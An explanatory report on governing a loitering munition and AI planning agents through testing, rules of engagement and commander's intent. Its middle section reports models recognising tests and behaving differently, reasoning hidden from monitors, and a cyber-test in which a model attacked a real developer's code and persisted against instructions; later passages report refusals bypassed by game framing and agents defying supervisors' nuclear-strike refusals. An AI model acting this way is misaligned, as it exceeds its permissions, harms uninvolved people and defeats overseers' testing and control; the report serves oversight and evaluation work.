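Unfamiliar vehicles are harder. Engineers can treat low confidence as a warning, but this method sometimes fails almost completely, as it did for the camera system in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration*. Another method uses the software's internal numbers to measure how much a new picture differs from the training pictures. That works only if the software has learned to detect the difference. If its training never required it to distinguish tall frames, it may treat a hay truck as an ordinary truck. Engineers can also train several models and look for disagreement, though models trained on the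 same pictures may all make the same mistake.

Even a good detector of unfamiliar vehicles gives many false warnings. Suppose 20 of the 404 vehicles in the box are of kinds missing from the training images, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of the rest. It would give 18 correct warnings and about 19 false ones, so an officer at headquarters might soon start ignoring it. In the munition, the same detector would be well worth having, because skipping a doubtful vehicle does little harm and the detector would miss only 2 of the 20 unfamiliar vehicles. The 90 per cent is probably too high, though, because testers can measure it only on unfamiliar vehicles they thought to include.

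The number of vehicles the munition flags can reveal a problem that individual pictures don't. It should flag about 6 in the whole box. If it flags 30 in the first ten minutes, either the software is failing or the staff have misjudged what is in the box, and either way it shouldn't attack. But this check works only if engineers have programmed the munition to count before it dives.

### Stop, return or ask

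Once the munition detects a problem, it can stop, return or refer the decision to an operator. Stopping may mean skipping one vehicle, or disarming itself and coming down in an empty area. Returning uses fuel, which shortens the search. A munition that can fly for an hour and takes 15 minutes to reach its search area could search for 45 minutes on a one-way trip, but only 30 if it has to fly back.

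Asking for approval requires a radio link, which an enemy will probably try to jam, so engineers have to decide what the munition does if no answer comes. It should treat silence as a refusal. If it attacks after waiting 30 seconds, jamming the link would let the strike go ahead without approval.

There is a reasonable argument for letting a munition carry on after it loses its link. If jamming always sends munitions home, an enemy can protect its radars with a cheap transmitter. The commander also had to judge every possible strike in the box before launch, and losing the link doesn't make that judgement wrong. But the argument holds only if the judgement did not depend on being able to recall the munition. A commander who accepted the risk because the staff could recall it if a convoy appeared no longer has that reason once the link is gone.

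It is more serious for a munition to lose track of its position than to lose its communications link. Nobody has assessed strikes outside the authorised area, so a munition that can't tell whether it is still inside that area should stop its attack. The commander should ask what the munition does in each case, and whether testers have jammed it in flight to find out.

### When a model recognises a test

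A narrow image classifier like the munition's receives a picture and returns a category and a score. It does not infer why it was shown the picture, so the problem of a system recognising a test does not arise.

General-purpose models that draft plans, or that work as agents carrying out long tasks with software tools, can often infer from the details of a scenario that it is probably an exercise. If a model behaves differently when it infers this, its test results may be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

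Suppose headquarters puts a planning agent through 300 exercises and it never exceeds its instructions. Normally, that would show with 95 per cent confidence that it exceeds them less than 1 per cent of the time. But suppose the agent took 270 of the exercises to be tests and would have behaved well in those regardless of how it behaves in real use. Then only the other 30 are evidence about real use, and they show with the same confidence only that the rate is below about 10 per cent. If the agent recognised all 300 as tests, the staff would have learned nothing about how it behaves when it takes the situation to be real.

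A model might also recognise every exercise and still behave the same in real operations, but a commander can't tell from the exercises alone whether it will.

### What developers have measured

Developers report some measurements in system cards, which describe a new model's testing. Willison (2025) quotes the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, in which Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on extreme scenarios such as blackmail. The model had often written that it seemed to be in a test, so Anthropic did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency.

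OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' past coding tasks with the new model. In 9.6 per cent of the replays, the model's written reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test, compared with 2.8 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the original work, which a mix of other models had done, the rate was 0.76 per cent. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found such signs in 41.1 per cent of its own test runs, and in 50.6 per cent when the model reasoned for longest. Apollo had only a few days for testing and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

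OpenAI's replays also produced a more encouraging result. When the company excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than its predecessor. Tests that the models said they recognised therefore don't explain the improvement, though it could still be due to tests they recognised without saying so.

Unspoken test recognition seems to be common. Anthropic describes test recognition in its Claude Mythos 5 model as "significant, and not always verbalized". For an earlier model, Mythos Preview, the company also looked for signs of it in the model's internal activity, and found them in about 29 per cent of transcripts, according to hugobowne's notes in *Evaluation Awareness*. The signs were only internal in 6.5 per cent of individual turns, while the model wrote about a test in 0.8 per cent. If those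 figures are right, a tester who reads only the text will miss most cases. Anthropic still thought the rate was low enough that, together with its other evidence, it had a fairly full understanding of the model's behaviour.

### Taking real use for a test

A system that mistakes real events for a simulation may be more dangerous for a commander than one that makes the opposite mistake. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was testing how well Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network. The testers had left internet access on, and the usual safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to plant malicious code in the work of a software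 developer unconnected to the test. It had written in its reasoning that the developer was simulated.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, which the Institute published in October, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in a closed simulation and included up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the developer was a real outsider. With more of this information, the model more often said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. But when it returned to its task, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers explicitly instructed it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Every clearly invalid argument it gave supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated, and the researchers suspect that its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task.

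This mistake would be easy to make in a military headquarters, because armies often run exercises with the same software, maps and message formats as operations. An agent that mistook a live operation for an exercise might send a fire order that it would otherwise have held for approval. The investigation covered only cybersecurity tasks, so it can't show how often that would happen, but it shows that telling an agent that the people are real may not be enough.

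Newer Claude models did much better than Mythos 5. Across 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 per cent of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3 per cent and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility unprompted in only 2 per cent of runs, but identified the purpose 45 per cent of the time when the researchers asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at recognising tests. Anthropic and the Institute disagree about the explanation, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

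A bad test result is more informative than a good one. The investigators advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even if the model writes that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing about interactions with real people. A commander should take a planning agent's failures in exercises seriously and be more cautious about relying on a clean record.

More realistic exercises would help, but hiding a test is hard. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* records that in April 2026 an agent inside one of the Institute's closed environments identified the organisation by name and inferred who one of its operators was. An exercise set in an invented country with tidy coordinates would probably be easier to recognise as a test. The staff could instead replay recorded days from real operations, much as OpenAI replayed coding tasks. When another model had to pick the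 real record from a pair, it wrongly chose OpenAI's replay 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected for a perfect imitation.

### The model's own explanation

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but reading it may not settle the question for the staff. In December 2026, the Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra did so on mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while earlier models did so on problems that would take about 6 minutes. A planning model might therefore choose the northern road without writing down why, and its later explanation would not be a reliable record of how it chose.

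*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that even when a model writes out its steps, current evidence doesn't establish that they reflect what produced the answer. The steps are still worth reading. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by METR, an independent evaluator, that access to a model's reasoning raised average catch rates from 52 to 80 per cent. Staff who read the reasoning might notice, for example, that a plan relies on a bridge the enemy has already destroyed. They still have to check such details independently, even when the reasoning looks sensible.

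### What to ask

The commander should ask what the munition senses, how old each input will be when it attacks, and which important facts about this box it can't represent. The staff then have to find those facts some other way or move the box. The commander should also ask which problems the munition can detect for itself and how it responds to each. The answers should come from flights in which testers deliberately caused those problems.

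For a planning agent, the commander should ask how often it took exercises for tests, how anyone found out, and whether it behaved differently in exercises where it showed no sign of doing so. The commander should also ask whether it has ever treated real work as an exercise, and what it could currently do without a person's approval if that happened. The test officer may not have a good answer about what the model recognises, but headquarters controls the agent's permissions and can still find out what the agent is able to send.

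## Writing the conditions of use into rules of engagement

A commander who knows that the munition misidentifies hay trucks as radars still has to turn that knowledge into orders a launch crew can follow, usually in the rules of engagement. According to the textbook chapter *Rules of Engagement*, such rules first appeared during the American conflict with North Korea in the 1950s and initially made little sense to the troops. Andrew Carswell, an ICRC delegate to the American and Canadian forces, warns that the law of war still does not translate easily into coherent rules of engagement.

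### How a force makes its rules

Real rules of engagement are mostly secret, which makes it hard for officers from different countries to teach or discuss them. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides a public menu of numbered rules they can use instead, many with blanks for an area, a weapon or a group of people. *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Tobias Vestner, Lieber Institute, 2024) mentions the handbook and a NATO document, MC 362/1, as templates for drafters.

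Operations staff usually draft the rules of engagement with a legal adviser, and national authorities or the governing body of an international organisation approve them. The rules can never permit what the law forbids, but a government might use them to forbid any attack, even a lawful one, in which civilian harm is foreseeable. Commanders further down may tighten the rules but can't loosen them, and a commander who finds a rule unclear has to ask for clarification.

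Under the handbook's approach, a force may do only what its rules permit, apart from defending itself. The handbook's menu of rules dates from 2009 and has no entry for autonomous weapons. A general permission to attack military objectives in an area may not cover the munition, because the handbook requires a separate rule before artillery may fire at something nobody can observe, and nobody observes the munition's target either. The brigade commander would do well to ask for a specific rule, and the menu has spare numbers for adding one.

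An operation order assigns the brigade its mission of clearing a path for helicopters, and the rules of engagement define what force it may use in doing so. A tactical directive may then restrict how troops use a particular weapon, and would normally contain conditions such as the munition's altitude. Vestner argues, however, that rules of engagement suit AI well because drafters can write them for one mission and change them as events require. Whether the launch crew sees all the conditions together probably matters more than which document contains them.

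To change a rule, a commander sends a request up the chain of command, explaining why the force needs the change and what will happen without it. If the higher headquarters authorises the change, the commander sends the units an implementing message, which may add further limits. Each message repeats every rule in force, so a unit needs to keep only the latest one. Some rules are "retained", meaning they are dormant until a named commander activates them.

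In the handbook's worked example, a naval commander enforcing sanctions asks for two new rules. The commander's superior allows force against anyone who forcibly interferes with the mission, but refuses entry into another state's waters because diplomacy is under way. The example also contains an error that a real headquarters would want to catch. In the explanation, the superior authorises rule 20C, which the force already had, but in the list below it the authorised rule is 20D.

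### Weapons hold, tight and free

Air-defence units have long worked under rules that delegate the decision to fire. The U.S. Army's *FM 3-01*, a 2020 manual on air and missile defence, describes three settings.

| Setting | When a unit may fire |
|---|---|
| Weapons hold | Only in self-defence or on a superior's order |
| Weapons tight (the normal setting) | At targets it has identified as hostile under the rules in force |
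| Weapons free | At anything it has not positively identified as friendly |

A commander can apply a setting to one weapon, one block of airspace or one type of aircraft. U.S. Air Force doctrine allows authority over these settings to pass down to the tactical level.

Weapons free permits an attack on an aircraft that nobody can identify, which weapons tight forbids. Weapons free may be workable in airspace that civilian traffic has left and where friendly aircraft keep to known routes. Over the brigade's box, the munition would attack any truck that nobody had shown to be friendly, which reverses the presumption of civilian status. The munition should never have a setting looser than weapons tight while civilians are on the road.

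How strict "weapons tight" is depends on the test for "hostile". Under the Army's manual, an aircraft may count as hostile if it begins an attack, appears to be in position for one, or doesn't send the right friendly code. Software can check a code easily, but a friendly aircraft with a broken transmitter would also fail the check. Ballistic missiles are easier to identify because their flight path is distinctive. Transmitting radars are probably more like missiles than aircraft in this respect.

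The manual also has several orders for stopping fire. "Cease fire" stops a unit from firing at a target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" also stops those missiles, if technically possible. "Engage hold" prevents a Patriot battery in automatic mode from engaging one specified target. A commander who orders the brigade's munitions to stop must say whether the order covers those already circling.

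If a battery loses all contact with headquarters, its commander takes over the decisions, within the rules and settings already in force. A munition has nobody aboard to take over, so the crew has to load complete instructions for lost contact before launch.

### What a machine can check

| Rule | What the munition can check | What people have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Its estimated position against a boundary | Who is inside the boundary today |
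| Time | Its clock | Whether the facts behind the order still hold |
| Type of target | Appearance and radar signals | Whether that type is a lawful target here |
| Number of attacks | Its own single dive | Whether to launch another |
| Hostile intent | Some outward signs | What the other side means by them |
| Surrender | At most, a few signals it has learned | Whether someone is giving up |
| Proportionality | A sum, using other people's numbers | The numbers, and whether the harm is excessive |

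Area, time, type of target and number of attacks are also the limits that the GGE on LAWS listed in its December 2025 draft.

Hostile intent means the threat of an imminent attack, and it justifies force in self-defence. Cole and colleagues list possible signs of it, such as aiming a weapon or pointing a radar beam at a ship, but they insist that no checklist can determine whether it exists. They also list ways for a crew to find out another party's intentions, including pointing a fire-control radar at them. An experienced captain may be able to tell an enquiry from a threat. If two navies programmed their ships to treat a radar beam as proof of hostile intent, one ship's attempt to learn the other's intentions could start a battle.

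The brigade avoids this problem because enemy radars are lawful targets whatever their crews intend. Surrender is harder to deal with, but the brigade can keep the munition away from places where crews are likely to surrender. Radar crews are more likely to give up once friendly troops are close enough to accept their surrender, so the launches should stop before those troops arrive.

### Writing the law as formulas

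Some researchers want to go further and encode the law itself. Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, turn the main rules on targeting into formulas. Their test of proportionality takes the incidental harm expected from an attack (*IH*) and its military advantage (*MA*), and allows the attack if

*IH* / *MA* ≤ *p*

where *p* is the most harm the law tolerates per unit of advantage. They call the work exploratory and do not claim that anyone could build the system.

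Writing the rules as a formula makes mistakes easier to find. Additional Protocol I requires an attacker who can choose between targets of similar military value to pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. The provision doesn't cover targets of different value, but the formula still selects one. It compares two possible attacks and selects the second if the first fails the test. The choice between a radar and a bridge could therefore depend on which was entered first, though a programmer could easily fix this.

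The formula for minimising harm is more debatable. It ranks plans by their ratio of harm to advantage, lowest first, so a plan that kills three civilians for 4 units of advantage (a ratio of 0.75) ranks above one that kills two for 2 units (a ratio of 1). A commander might be able to defend choosing the first plan, but that choice doesn't minimise civilian deaths.

Getting the right numbers is much harder. For a radar parked beside an occupied farmhouse, the software would enter zero for the expected harm, do the division correctly and approve the attack. Somebody also has to choose *p* and assign the radar a value, and that value may change within the hour. The ICRC argues that the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions presuppose an assessment of the particular context.

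Schieman, in *LAWS and the Law*, identifies three difficulties that better sensors alone probably wouldn't remove. First, rules differ in kind, and a ban on attacking hospitals works quite differently from a ban on excessive harm. Second, the same words can mean different things, so a "military vehicle" may be a tank in one order and a requisitioned bus in another. Third, following the law requires reasoning about the whole situation, because almost any fact can matter, such as a report that a ceasefire began ten minutes ago. Schieman treats these difficulties as an ambitious research agenda, leaving open whether machines will eventually overcome them.

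These objections are strong against software that approves attacks, but much weaker against software that can only refuse them. Kwik and colleagues include a function that would let a weapon block its own use if it were unlawful by nature. The Cove describes an Australian proposal from 2018, "minimally-just autonomy", under which a weapon would learn to avoid attacking protected objects or anyone signalling surrender. If the munition refused to attack anything marked with a red cross, the enemy might paint crosses on its radars, although this is illegal. The brigade would lose some targets, but the refusal wouldn't put any more trucks at risk. But staff might come to treat "no protected sign detected" as permission to attack.

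According to the Lieber Institute's *Compliance by Design II*, American weapons reviewers ask whether a system's autonomous functions can stay within lawful limits under realistic conditions. An encoded boundary or time limit can help with that even if the software cannot interpret the law.

### Limits in place of knowledge

A limit on use can protect civilians even when nobody knows how the software would classify their vehicles. Kwik and colleagues point out that a weapon that is very poor at telling military from civilian objects isn't necessarily indiscriminate if it operates only underwater. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the legal principle of distinction restricts when, where and within what limits a force may use autonomous weapons, but can't justify a blanket ban on existing ones.

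Suppose engineers add a receiver to the brigade's munition, so that it attacks only vehicles that both look like radars and emit radar signals. In new trials, it recognises 320 of 400 radars and misclassifies 1 of 2,000 trucks. In the box, it should then flag

4 × 0.80 = 3.2 radars

400 × 0.0005 = 0.2 trucks

so about 94 per cent of the vehicles it flags (3.2 / 3.4) would be radars. But a single error is thin evidence for such a low rate. At the upper bound, about 0.24 per cent, the munition would flag 0.95 trucks and the share would fall to 77 per cent, well below the 0.9 threshold.

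More testing could close that gap. To raise the cautious figure to 90 per cent with 400 trucks in the box, testers would have to show the munition about 3,300 more trucks without it making another mistake. The brigade could instead keep most traffic out of the box, for example by redrawing it to leave out the main road and warning drivers to stay off the smaller roads for two hours. If 40 trucks remain and all four radars are still inside, the cautious figure rises to about 97 per cent.

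| What the munition requires | Trucks in the box | Share of flagged vehicles that are radars, at the trial rate | The same share at the upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks like a radar | 400 | 66% | 53% |
| Looks like a radar and emits radar signals | 400 | 94% | 77% |
| Looks like a radar and emits radar signals | 40 | 99% | 97% |

The drawback of closing the roads is that the radar crews will probably hear the warning too and may move their radars or switch them off. Waiting for night isn't an alternative, because the munition hasn't been tested in darkness.

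The share also depends on how many radars are left. When the box holds 40 trucks, the cautious figure is 97 per cent with four radars, 94 per cent with two and 89 per cent with one. Once the last radar is gone, every attack is a mistake. A brigade that keeps launching until a launch produces no attack will therefore run its highest risk of a mistaken attack at the end.

Three munitions would be a sensible maximum here. If the first two each destroy a radar, two radars will remain for the third. Artillery would then attack the remaining radars, with an officer checking each target. A maximum also helps if every estimate is wrong, because three munitions can dive at no more than three vehicles. The box would still fail the ICRC's proposed condition that no civilians be present.

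### A draft rule

The brigade could request this rule under one of the handbook's spare numbers:

> The brigade may use loitering munitions to attack mobile air-defence radars inside the revised box between 10:00 and 12:00 today. It may launch no more than three, one at a time. Each munition must identify its target both by camera and by radar signals from the same vehicle.

The handbook's menu already has a rule requiring identification by a stated combination of means, such as electro-optical sensors and intercepted signals. The drafters should name the sensors, because the handbook's "visual means" includes binoculars and periscopes, and it is unclear whether software analysing a camera feed would count. They should also prevent staff from counting one image as two sources when headquarters software labels a vehicle in a drone image and an officer then looks at the same image.

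The permission would depend on what the brigade knows before each launch.

| What must hold | Who establishes it | Who may waive it |
|---|---|---|
| No more than 60 civilian trucks in the box, on a count less than 30 minutes old | Intelligence staff | The division commander, up to 75 trucks |
| At least two working radars in the box | Intelligence staff | The division commander |
| A report that the previous munition hit a radar or nothing | Drone crew | The division commander, if there is no report |
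| Daylight, clear air and a flying height within the tested range | Launch crew | Nobody |
| The same software version as in the trials with the receiver | Technician | Nobody |
| Flight tests in which the munition disarmed when it lost its position or ran out of time | Test officer | Nobody |
| No friendly ground troops near the radars, and no sign of surrender | Operations staff | Nobody |
| Expected civilian harm that is not excessive | Brigade commander, with legal advice | Nobody |

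With 75 trucks and two radars in the box, the cautious figure is 90 per cent, so the division commander can use the whole margin without lowering the standard. Going beyond 75 trucks would lower it, and whoever set the standard should decide whether to allow that and record the reason. The division commander may also know about a radar that the brigade's staff have missed. But being more senior doesn't give the commander evidence about how the munition works in smoke, and nobody can waive the law. If a munition hits anything other than a radar, the launches stop.

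Before sending the request, the staff should test the draft on awkward cases. *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) describes situations without legal answers, partly so that forces can test their rules of engagement. One such case for this rule is a convoy of refugees that enters the box ten minutes after a launch, while the enemy is jamming the radio.

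### After an update

The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. The other side updates its software in response. A brigade in that position badly wants the new version but has hardly any evidence about it.

After an update to the munition, the draft rule's boundary and hours would still hold, but its limit of 60 trucks would lapse because the staff calculated it from the old version's error rate. The simplest solution is to make the whole rule "retained" after any update, which would suspend it until the division commander had seen new trial figures and a lawyer had decided whether the change needed a fresh legal review.

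In the meantime, the brigade could keep some munitions on the old software, unless the enemy's trick has made it useless. It could also request a stricter rule for the new version, allowing one munition in a box with no civilian vehicles.

### Self-defence

Rules of engagement usually do not restrict self-defence. The U.S. Army treats it as inherent in every setting, including weapons hold, and the textbook chapter states that rules of engagement never limit it. Cole and colleagues, however, found that states differ. Some let commanders restrict self-defence, some regard defending one's unit as a duty as well as a right, and some don't extend the right to protecting another country's citizens.

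Suppose a radar starts guiding missiles at the brigade's helicopters while 400 trucks are in the box. The brigade may attack that radar to protect the crews, but the munition is poorly suited to this because it attacks the first match it finds, which might be a different radar or a truck on the far side of the box. Force in self-defence must be necessary and no greater than the threat requires, and the ban on indiscriminate attacks still applies.

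The draft rule should therefore state that it doesn't restrict self-defence by other means, and that self-defence doesn't justify releasing the munition when the conditions aren't met. A country that refuses to limit self-defence in its rules might get much the same result by letting only the brigade commander authorise a launch.

### Allies with different rules

Allies often fight together under different rules of engagement. Cole and colleagues advise them to negotiate over the differences instead of settling for the lowest common denominator, and to tell each other about any that remain. They suggest a table with a row for each rule and a column for each country. Their sample table shows that only one of four navies may board ships, so a commander can see which one to send.

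A table like that can show which ally may launch the munition, but is less helpful when one ally's information guides another's weapon. If an allied drone crew counts the trucks in the box, the brigade needs to know whether the crew included vans and tractors. The handbook's menu has rules that permit or forbid using another force's information to identify targets, and the brigade could request a similar rule for traffic counts.

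NATO's principles for AI call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", a phrase every ally can accept but interpret differently. In an imagined case in The Cove, a commander receives a target from an ally's system and has to ask the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The article proposes five questions for the legal officer to answer before such a strike. These include whether evidence other than the AI's output shows the target to be lawful, and whether Australian rules authorise the strike whatever standard the ally built into its system. The legal officer in the story has thirty seconds, so it would be better to settle the question about Australian rules before the operation starts, leaving more time to check the target.

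Persi Paoli and colleagues report that many disagreements between states about autonomous weapons come from much older ones about the law of war. A table that allies drew up for artillery may therefore already show some of the differences that will affect the munition.

### The risk to soldiers

Strict conditions can lead to soldiers' deaths. If the munition doesn't attack a radar because the radar isn't transmitting, that radar may later guide a missile into a helicopter.

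Rough numbers can help show which conditions are worth that risk. If the brigade had enough munitions to attack everything they flagged, requiring a radar signal would lower the expected number of radars hit from 3.8 to 3.2, and the expected number of trucks hit from 2 to 0.2. Suppose each surviving radar has a 5 per cent chance of bringing down a helicopter with ten people aboard. The extra 0.6 surviving radars would then lead to 0.3 soldiers' deaths on average, while the requirement would save 1.8 drivers. Each radar would need a 30 per cent chance of bringing down a helicopter for the expected deaths to be equal.

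The case for closing the roads is less clear. At the trial rate, it would save only another 0.18 drivers, or about 0.85 on the cautious figure. If arranging the closure leaves an infantry company under fire for two more hours, the delay could easily kill more people than the closure would save. It therefore makes sense to let a superior relax the traffic limit but not the requirement for a radar signal.

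Strict conditions are hardest to justify when troops have only seconds to react. The U.S. Army delegates decisions about incoming rockets and small drones to the lowest level because such engagements can't wait for approval. A brigade planning to attack radars hours before a helicopter flight usually has time to count trucks. The Army also controls air-defence fire closely because of the constant risk of shooting down its own aircraft. Strict rules can therefore protect soldiers too, including those in the brigade's own supply trucks, which may look much like the farmers' trucks from 1,000 metres up.

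If the commander still thinks a condition puts the troops in too much danger, he or she can argue this in the request for a change. The handbook's procedure requires the request to state the consequences of a refusal, so the superior would have to consider the risk to the helicopters before answering.

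## Whether the system will act within the commander's intent

The draft rule sets out what the munition may attack, but not what the attack is for. Soldiers need to know the purpose because orders go out of date. If a captain is ordered to hold a bridge and finds it already destroyed, the captain can do something useful only if they know why the bridge mattered.

### Purpose, key tasks and end state

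Mission command means giving subordinates a goal and the reason for it, and letting them choose the method. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019) traces it to Prussian reformers who realised, after Napoleon beat their army at Jena, that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff.

Besides the purpose and the end state (the conditions that should exist when the operation ends), the American manual lets a commander's intent include key tasks for the force as a whole. The statement should fit in a short paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. The brigade commander's might read:

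> The purpose is to get our helicopters across the valley between 11:00 and 11:40. The key task is to keep the air-defence radars in the box silent for those 40 minutes. The end state is that the helicopters are across and the people who live in the valley are unharmed.

Subordinates follow the plan until it no longer fits the situation. Then they have a duty to depart from it if that serves the purpose, and the manual calls this initiative "required, not just permitted". If there is time, they should contact the commander first. They should also weigh the benefit against the risk of disrupting the rest of the operation.

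One of the manual's examples is the American parachute assault on Sicily in July 1943, when winds of up to 40 knots blew the troops far from their drop zones. Instead of waiting to regroup, small groups attacked whatever enemy positions were nearby, and some German reports put their strength at ten times the true figure. These attacks worked because the paratroopers knew the purpose of the landing, but a munition that drifted out of its assigned area and attacked whatever looked military would be disastrous.

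Even people don't always get this much freedom. The American manual advises tighter control where trust is low, where the law or ethics are unclear, or where several units must act at exact times, as in an air assault. The helicopter crossing needs that kind of timing, so a human drone crew would have little say over when to fire.

British doctrine is similar. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Doctrine* says that trust comes only from shared experience, training and testing, and that commanders should give some subordinates more freedom than others. The ministry's *Developing Command and Control* (2025) says mission command is still valid at the tactical level. It also says people should remain central to command despite AI, both for their judgement and in case the technology fails.

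### The radar beside the clinic

Suppose one radar crew hears the brigade's warning to drivers, switches its radar off and parks beside a clinic. At 11:05 a munition of the original version, which recognises radars by camera alone, detects the radar. It dives at the radar because its instruction is to destroy radars.

The munition followed its instruction exactly. But the radar was already silent, so the strike endangered patients for almost no military benefit and used up the only munition overhead. The draft rule allows one launch at a time and a replacement takes 15 minutes to arrive, so the other three crews could transmit for more than a third of the crossing with no munition above them. A lieutenant who was flying a drone by remote control and knew about the helicopters would probably have left the parked radar alone and watched for the others.

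A rough calculation shows how much the purpose matters. With the earlier 5 per cent risk to a ten-person helicopter, destroying a transmitting radar saves 0.5 lives on average. If a crew that has switched its radar off has a one-in-ten chance of switching it back on during the crossing, destroying the radar saves only 0.05. The vehicle looks the same in both cases, but a strike that kills 0.2 patients on average would save more lives than it took if the radar were transmitting, and take four times as many as it saved if the radar were off.

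The silent radar is still a lawful target in itself, and an army facing a long campaign might want it destroyed. A commander who wants that should include its destruction in the end state.

The version with a receiver, which the draft rule requires, would not attack the silent radar unless engineers let it count a signal from ten minutes earlier. But it would still dive at the first transmitting radar it found, even if a ridge kept that radar from ever detecting the helicopters.

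Keeping radars from transmitting may be a better result than striking one. Crews who know that a munition overhead attacks whatever transmits have a good reason to keep their radars off. The munition can search for 45 minutes, so one that arrived at 11:00 could circle through the whole crossing, hit nothing and still fully achieve the purpose. Anyone who judged the flight by the number of radars destroyed would record it as a failure.

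### What could stand in for training and trust

Mission command relies on things that people build up by working together. With a machine, the commander needs other evidence.

| What people rely on | Evidence to ask for with a machine |
|---|---|
| Shared training | Results from this brigade's own exercises, including some in which the plan stops making sense halfway through |
| Trust built over time | A log of decisions by the same software version, including attacks it declined to make |
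| Explaining the order back | Its plan for several awkward cases, compared with what it then did in them |
| Asking when an order doesn't fit | How often it stopped and asked when it should have, and how often it asked needlessly |
| Refusing an unlawful order | Tests in which an authorised user gives such an order in several different wordings |

Officers have long explained orders back to their commanders. In April 1864, Ulysses Grant wrote to William Sherman to tell him what he wanted done, left the method to him and asked for his plan. Sherman restated the aim in his own words, which showed Grant that he had understood it. Staff can ask a language model to restate an order too, but a fluent restatement is weaker evidence that the model will act within the commander's intent, because one model, Mythos 5, could acknowledge the harm in an attack and still carry on with it.

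Refusals need testing in different wordings because a small change in wording can remove them. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game.

Examinations help less. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models with 519 prompts based on the American law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics regulations. A poor score would be a good reason to reject a model, but a model that shows it knows the rules by scoring well could still break them when a mission is going badly, just as a lieutenant with excellent exam marks can.

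The system's ability to ask the staff questions, and the staff's ability to override it, depend on the link between them as much as on the model. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats the channel through which people delegate intent, watch the system and override it as a separate component. Testers should therefore try it under jamming. But a lieutenant is trustworthy partly because he or she can go to prison for firing on a clinic and may have friends aboard the helicopters, and an AI system has no substitute for these.

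### Where the gap comes from

A fixed classifier has no access to the commander's purpose, so it can't misinterpret that purpose. Before launch, the staff can work out where the classifier's rule, "attack whatever looks like a radar and transmits", departs from the purpose, "keep the helicopters safe". They can then narrow the gap by limiting the area, the hours and the number of launches. The gap also stays much the same from one flight to the next, which makes it easier to plan for.

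Planning software often searches for the plan with the highest score, but the score may not fully capture the commander's purpose. If the staff score plans by radars destroyed, the software will favour the radars that are easiest to hit, wherever they are. If they score plans by how little the radars transmit between 11:00 and 11:40, the highest-scoring plan might be an artillery barrage that keeps every crew in its shelter, including the crew beside the clinic. The staff can add a penalty for shelling near the clinic once they think of it. A more powerful search makes the problem worse, because it is better at finding plans that score well only because of something the staff left out.

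A language-model agent can read the commander's intent. Given information about the helicopters, it may well work out that a silent radar beside a clinic is best left alone, which the classifier could never do. But it might also try to keep the radars silent by promising the crews over the radio that the brigade won't attack them if they switch off, which would commit the commander to a truce nobody wanted. The gap between the agent's actions and the commander's intent is probably smaller than the classifier's in most situations, but it is much harder to predict.

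Armies might also use such models to pass orders down. SpaceWar quotes a US Marine colonel, Robert Gerbracht, who wants assurance that an AI would pass on his intent "in the spirit in which it was given". If a model's summary for the launch crew kept the key task but left out the purpose, the crew would have only the task to work from, as the munition does.

### Language models in war games

Much of the published evidence on how general-purpose models pursue military aims comes from simulated international crises, far above brigade level. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) tested models that are now several generations old. The models ran invented countries, choosing actions that ranged from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help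 Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), every model showed significant escalation at the start, although peaceful actions were more common overall. Escalation came in sudden jumps that followed no reliable pattern, and a few ended in nuclear use.

The same 2026 paper describes a later experiment with 12 models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, in which agents launched nuclear strikes in defiance of their supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. Such disobedience is more relevant to intent than escalation is, because a commander can allow for an aggressive adviser but not for an agent that ignores a refusal.

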